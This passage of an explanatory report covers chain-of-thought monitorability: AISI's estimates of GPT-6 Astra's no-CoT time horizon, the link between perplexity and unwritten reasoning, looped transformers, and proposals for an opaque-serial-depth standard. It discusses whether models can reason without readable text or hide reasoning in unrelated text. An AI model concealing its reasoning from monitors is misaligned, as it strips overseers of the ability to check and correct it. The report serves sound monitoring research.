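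Mouseli and Moayedi's lock experiment suggests that the content of the written reasoning affected what Qwen3-8B did, since dots of the same length as the reasoning did not help and swapping in reasoning about an unlocked file often changed the model's action. The experiment did not test whether the activations already contained the decision before the model wrote the plan. In the grid experiment, which tracked the choice of action over time, the model typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning.

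Hard problems provide the best evidence that a model's written steps are part of its computation and not only a report of it. If the usual conjecture is true, a long enough version of the five-cup problem takes more sequential computation than a fixed number of layers can do without written steps. METR found that when models needed a chain of thought to use a clue, their text almost always showed that they had used it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* similarly reports no sign that GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model of September 2026, could hide the reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text.

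The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this does not settle what such text reveals, because a model may have to write down part of a calculation without writing down why it is doing it. This is a fair objection to treating the text as a full explanation, but the model may still need the text to complete the calculation.

Wang's conclusion is more limited than the paper's title. Wang proposes latent states as the default assumption, but accepts that written steps or extra computation may matter more for some tasks. The evidence supports studying activations as well as text. Its support for the idea that written steps are usually unnecessary on hard problems is much weaker, because many of the clearest examples of early answers come from questions that a model can largely answer without written steps.

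### How much models can do without writing

Problems that are hard for one model may be easy for a better one, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning (its no-CoT capability). AISI uses mathematics problems and rates their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them.

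Researchers often express such results as a time horizon, usually the difficulty at which the model is right half the time. They can estimate it by fitting a curve such as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 T - \log_2 t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the time a person would need, $T$ is the horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as problems get harder. If $T$ is 40 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the model solves 73% of 20-minute problems, half of 40-minute problems and 27% of 80-minute problems. The minutes describe the problem, not how long the model works on it.

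AISI published its latest results on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes without written steps. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

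The exact figure for Astra is uncertain. AISI had also tested the model for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the result at about 30 minutes. AISI warned at the time that its testing was limited and that contamination (the model having seen some of the test problems, or very similar ones, during training) might have inflated the estimate.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis, gives a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes and a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. According to the analysis, existing tests have too few long problems to measure such a capable model reliably. Even the bottom of the wider range is above 6 minutes, so the estimates consistently indicate that Astra improved on earlier models, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Outsiders have few ways to check the estimates because they cannot switch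 off the model's reasoning.

A horizon of 40 minutes also does not mean that a model does 40 minutes of human reasoning internally. Human time includes recalling a method, trying ideas that fail, calculating and checking. A model that recognises the right method immediately may need only the calculation, and can do parts of that in parallel. The choice of method can greatly change the time needed: adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes a student hours, but a student who knows the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gets 500,500 almost at once.

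So a longer horizon could come from more computation in each pass, better methods, or familiarity with more problems. Contamination is the extreme case of the last, since a model that remembers an answer does not need to derive it. Fascendini and colleagues changed the facts in their riddles. Similarly, changing a number that determines the answer to each problem would help separate remembered answers from computed ones.

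If a model can derive an answer without writing out the steps, a correct direct answer is not a sign of pattern matching, and chain-of-thought prompting will add little to accuracy on that problem. If the model only remembers the answer, it will fail when the facts change, and written steps might still help.

### Why better prediction may reduce the need to write

In November 2026, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study by OpenAI, linked no-CoT capability to how well a model predicts text. The measure they used is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

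$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Perplexity is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. If a text has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen evenly among four possibilities each time. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss, which pretraining is designed to reduce. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. It produces a base model, which developers then train further.

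Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower base-model perplexity were better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and that some architecture changes also helped. They describe this ability, which they call no-CoT capability, as an imperfect proxy for how hard it is to follow a model's reasoning from its text.

Learning to predict human text plausibly trains models to do unwritten computation, because people leave out steps when they write. A writer might say that a hall has 17 rows of 23 seats and then give the total as 391 without showing the calculation. To predict "391", a model has to multiply within a single pass. Predicting many such sentences well requires more and more unwritten computation. Reinforcement learning with long chains of thought creates less pressure to compute this way, because the model can write down as many intermediate results as it needs.

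draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence and finds a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and the no-CoT capabilities of the finished models. The post concludes that improving perplexity reliably makes models better at working without written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depended less on their chains points in the same direction.

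A correlation across models does not prove that perplexity is the cause. Models with low perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, and may have trained on more mathematics. Testing versions of one model saved at different points in pretraining would remove some of these differences, but later versions would still have seen more examples.

OpenAI's history fits the link fairly well. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published perplexity scores for its models in November 2026 and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen substantially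 by GPT-6.2. If perplexity determines no-CoT capability, unwritten reasoning should have improved little before GPT-5.3 and quickly afterwards. The jump that AISI found with Astra roughly fits this prediction.

But perplexity is hard to compare between different kinds of model, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. If a model treats the word "unlocked" as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If it treats the word as two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the word is just as probable, but the perplexity is 4. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text, which may affect the comparison. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text to measure the scores, and that the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the trend may be an artifact.

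### Looped transformers

Developers can also increase unwritten computation by changing the network. A looped transformer sends information through the same block of layers several times, not just once, before it produces a token. If a network has $a$ layers before the loop, $k$ layers inside it and $b$ layers after it, and goes around $r$ times, the number of layers applied in sequence is

$$a + rk + b.$$

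If a network has three parts of 20 layers each and runs the middle part four times, it applies 20 + 80 + 20 = 120 layers, although it has only 60 different ones. This method is usually called recurrent depth.

In the five-cup problem, if one round of the block can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, each extra round doubles the number of shuffles that the model can combine without writing down any arrangements. If the number of rounds is fixed, the model's serial depth is still fixed, so a long enough sequence of shuffles will exceed it. A model that adds rounds as the sequence gets longer can avoid this limit.

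With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, one written token can carry at most 17 bits. The loop instead passes on the whole list of activations, which contains thousands of numbers with no obvious translation into words. Some researchers call this "neuralese".

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reports that looped transformers appeal to developers because studies have found they can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. A looped transformer can still write a chain of thought, because each complete pass still produces a token, but it can do more computation between tokens. Every transformer does some computation that it does not write down, so looping changes how much is hidden and does not necessarily remove the written reasoning.

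### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Kahn's article responded to a report in The Information that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of Astra. The details of the design come from press reporting. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said that the report had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. Sheffield and colleagues reported that he has also said the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

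If that is right, looping has not increased Astra's serial depth enormously. A modest increase could still matter for some problems, and the relationship between layers and minutes of human work is not fixed. But doubling the depth alone probably would not raise the time horizon from 6 minutes to 30 or 40. Most of that increase would have to come from how the model uses its layers, or from contamination of the test.

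OpenAI's explanation, given by Tomek Korbak, then a researcher there, is that Astra is harder to monitor because it is more intelligent, not because of changes in architecture or training pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general progress probably doesn't fully explain the change. The post puts the horizon expected from Astra's other abilities at 5 to 9 minutes and lists recurrent depth among the possible causes of the rest.

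Architecture and better prediction are hard to separate as explanations for the improvement, because looping may itself help a model predict text and so lower its perplexity. If it does, comparing models with equal perplexity would understate looping's contribution. OpenAI could test this by training two models, one with the loop and one without, on the same data with the same amount of computation, and measuring both perplexity and no-CoT capability.

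Several of the people Kahn interviewed or quoted were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until models did most of their reasoning in a form that nobody could read. Pachocki expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to architecture, but says that strengthening it is a core goal of OpenAI's research. A year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several major laboratories and universities, had called the chance to read models' reasoning "new and fragile".

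Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, asked Pachocki to help create an industry standard with clear technical specifications. Such a standard could include opaque serial depth, which limits how long a model can compute before it has to write something readable. It would also have to measure what the model can do within that depth, because Astra's results suggest that a model can become much better at working without written steps even if its depth changes little.
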